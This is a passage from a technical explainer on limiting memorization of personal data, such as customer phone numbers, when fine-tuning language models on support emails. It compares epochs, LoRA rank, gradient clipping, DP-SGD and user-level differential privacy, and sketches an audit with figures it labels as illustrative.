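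The penalty also leaves some risk below the margin. With a margin of 0.1, a phone number with a probability of 0.1 incurs no penalty, yet 29 random samples would have a 95% chance of including it. Because Slack and Al Moubayed varied the number of epochs but not the number of copies, their results do not show how well either method protects a passage with 40 copies in the fine-tuning data.

Shorter training is a poor substitute for removing the refund customer's number from the files. Training for one epoch instead of three would cut the number's presentations from 120 to 40. If copies and epochs are interchangeable, a rough estimate from the curves fitted earlier is that this would reduce the chance of extraction from 44% to about 2% for Gemma-3-1B. The chance would still be about 80% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 90% for Gemma-2-2B.

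### Training fewer weights with LoRA

LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to the original weights $W_0$, so that $W=W_0+BA$, and the rank $r$ sets the size of $B$ and $A$. For a 2,000 × 2,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning changes 4 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 64,000. Many firms use LoRA to save memory, and it may also leave a model less room to store individual passages.

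To test whether LoRA reduces memorization, Bossy and colleagues added real medical records, with identifying details already replaced, to medical question-and-answer data. They included 30% of the records ten times each. Models fine-tuned with LoRA memorized up to ten times less than fully fine-tuned models, with similar accuracy. The reduction was much smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B.

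The rank made a large difference. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of 50-token targets reproduced exactly was:

| LoRA rank | Records with one copy | Records with ten copies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

Bossy and colleagues lowered the learning rate as they raised the rank, so rank alone may not explain the effect they measured. A lower learning rate would normally reduce memorization, so the true effect of rank could be even larger.

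Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying with LoRA even when each training document appeared 20 times. However, they ran the duplication tests on the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) and let it generate text freely instead of prompting it with the openings of training documents. Their result therefore shows how much training text the model is likely to reproduce by accident, but a targeted attack could extract more.

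The firm should not treat a rank of 16 as safe. Noor and colleagues used that rank in all their experiments, and Gemma-2-2B still reproduced 88% of the details with ten copies. Their task was easier, because the model had to produce only one address or phone number, whereas Bossy and colleagues required 50 exact tokens. But the firm is worried about a short number, so Noor and colleagues' result is more relevant.

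### Clipping gradients

DP-SGD changes how each training step uses the examples in a batch. If $g_j$ is the gradient for example $j$, the step uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_j}{\max(1,\lVert g_j\rVert/C)}+\text{noise}\right)$$

The division, called clipping, shrinks any gradient longer than $C$ to that length. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to $C$. Some developers clip gradients without adding noise, which gives no formal guarantee but reduces accuracy only slightly.

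Clipping limits the influence of one example in one batch. If a phone number appears in 40 emails, each email can still contribute up to the limit, so repetition can gradually overcome the protection.

Noor and colleagues compared ordinary training with clipping alone, keeping the data, learning rate and number of epochs the same. Extraction changed as follows:

| Model | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
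|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64% → 2% | 95% → 39% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% → 41% | 94% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% → 0.3% | 8% → 6% | 62% → 83% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 0.3% | 46% → 45% |

Clipping raised the half-extraction point from about 8 copies to a little over 20 for LLaMA, and from 5 to 11 for Gemma-2. This would help customers whose numbers appear ten times but would do little for the refund customer.

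In Gemma-3, clipping increased extraction at 50 copies by much more than the variation between seeds. Extraction with random sampling rose similarly, from 53% to 82%. Clipping may have made training more effective in general, so that the model learned both the task and the repeated details better. Its accuracy on the sentence-comparison task also rose, from 74.6% to 78.3%, but Noor and colleagues did not test this explanation. The firm would need to measure how clipping affects extraction in its own model before relying on it.

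### Adding noise with DP-SGD

When Noor and colleagues added noise as well, with privacy parameters $\varepsilon=5$ and $\delta=0.00001$, extraction stopped. They tested 800 records on four models with three seeds each, and none of the 9,600 tests produced the right address or number. Drawing ten random outputs per record did not produce a correct one either.

The total of 9,600 makes the result look more precise than it is. Each model had only 80 different records with 50 copies each, so by the rule of three, one model's true extraction rate at 50 copies could still be as high as 3.7%.

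The models also became much worse at their tasks:

| Model | Sorting news by topic | Comparing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% → 78% | 79% → 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% → 83% | 87% → 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90% → 75% | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 89% → 48% | 54% → 32% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Part of the reduction in extraction may be because these models learned so little. It would be useful to compare the DP-SGD model with an ordinary model whose training was stopped early, at the same accuracy.

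Better training settings can reduce the loss of accuracy from DP-SGD. When Noor and colleagues chose the settings for each model separately, DP-SGD lowered Gemma-2's accuracy on the sentence task from 87% to 79% and Gemma-3's from 81% to 72%, and the models still reproduced none of the details. LLaMA's accuracy still fell from 80% to 47%.

VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect data added during ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model reproduced 46% of the details that had 50 copies in that data. To get a privacy guarantee for its emails, the firm has to use DP-SGD during its own fine-tuning.

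### How repetition weakens the guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much a single record can change the result of training. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ by one record, and $S$ is any set of possible results. A training method $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Suppose, for example, that training without the refund customer's record would produce, with probability $q$, a model that completes a certain prompt with that customer's number. Adding the record can raise this probability to at most $e^\varepsilon q+\delta$. The noise calculation already accounts for the number of epochs, so a record that training presents three times still counts as one record.

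Forty emails containing the same number are 40 records, however. A standard result called group privacy extends the guarantee to $k$ records by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with

$$k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

Suppose the attacker knows the area code and has to guess seven digits. Without any of the customer's emails in the data, the model would produce the right number about once in ten million tries. With Noor and colleagues' settings, the guarantee gives these limits:

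| Copies | $\varepsilon$ for the group | $\delta$ for the group | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0025% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 0.66 | 99% |
| 4 | 20 | 131 | No limit |

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a $\delta$ above 1 makes the inequality true whatever the model does. This happens from the fourth copy onwards, where the guarantee provides no protection. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives a slightly tighter formula for $\delta$, but the result still exceeds 1 at four copies.

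In Noor and colleagues' experiment, 450 of the 800 records had five or more copies. None of these 450 was extracted, which is encouraging, but this bound does not rule out extraction by a stronger attack.

The standard bound applies to any differentially private method, so it is looser than necessary for DP-SGD. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a more exact calculation based on how many of the $k$ records are likely to fall in the same batch. The resulting $\varepsilon$ is finite at a fixed $\delta$ even for large groups, but Ganesh also shows that it grows at least in proportion to the number of copies. For 50 copies, an $\varepsilon$ of 5 becomes at least 250, which offers no practical protection because it allows a probability to grow by a factor of $e^{250}$.

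### Protecting people instead of emails

The solution is to apply the guarantee to all of a person's data together. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested two ways of doing this on the Enron emails, treating each sender as one person. Senders had a median of two emails in the training data, but one had 5,049. If the guarantee had applied to each email separately, that sender would have had far less protection than the others.

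One method keeps at most a fixed number of emails from each sender and adds enough noise to protect each sender's remaining emails as a group. This discards most of the data from frequent senders. The other method draws a batch of people instead of a batch of emails. For each person, it averages the gradients from several emails and clips the average. It then adds noise. Each person's influence on a training step is limited to one clipped gradient, however many emails they have written.

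Both methods made the model noticeably worse at predicting email. With up to ten emails per sender and no privacy protection, GPT-2's perplexity was 19.5. The group method raised it to 28.5 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon=1$. The method that samples people raised it to 29.9 and 34.0 at the same settings. Neither method was clearly better.

The firm also has to decide which emails belong to which person, and grouping them by sender is often wrong. The refund customer sent 40 messages, and agents quoted his number in 30 replies. Grouping by sender would count those replies as the agents' data, so his protection would not cover them. Grouping by customer account would put all 70 emails together.

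Grouping emails by customer account would not protect the part-time agent, whose signature appears in emails to many customers. No simple grouping protects both the agent and the customers, because one email can contain several people's details. The firm should delete signatures before training and group the remaining text by customer account.

### A before-and-after audit

Suppose the firm starts with the least disruptive measures. It deletes quoted text, signatures and footers, replaces every phone number its search finds, and trains for one epoch instead of three. It keeps LoRA at a rank of 16 and adds clipping.

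The firm should test the old and new models with the same prompts and targets, taken from the original files because the cleaned files no longer contain the passages it is trying to protect. It should also plant made-up numbers in both sets of training data and exempt them from replacement. Trying to extract those numbers would show whether a real number that the search missed could be extracted.

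The results might look like this (the figures are made up):

| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the legal footer | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Agents' phone numbers extracted | 60 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Customers' own details extracted | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Planted numbers with 16 copies extracted | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Planted numbers with one copy extracted | 3 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
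| Control numbers never in the data | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Drafts that agents send unchanged | 64% | 61% |

The probability that the model still assigns to the footer is not a concern, because the wording is public and the base model had already memorized some of it. The one agent's number does need investigation, so the firm searches its cleaned files. It finds that the agent wrote her number with full stops between the digits, so the original search missed it in 35 emails. The firm corrects that search and trains again.

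The correction matters because 40% of the planted numbers with 16 copies were still extracted under the new training settings alone, so any number whose copies the search repeatedly misses remains at risk. To find out how much each measure contributes, the firm would need further runs that each leave out one measure.

If the firm cannot retrain immediately, it can filter out any phone number in a draft that does not appear in the current conversation or the customer's record. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the financial-news experiment described earlier, propose adjusting the model's internal activations during generation when they resemble those linked to memorized text. Both measures leave the weights unchanged, so they don't protect against someone who obtains the model and runs it without the filter or the adjustment.

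The firm can also estimate how many customers remain at risk. None of the 300 numbers planted once were extracted, but the true extraction rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if the corrected search still misses 200 numbers that appear once, about two of them could be extractable.
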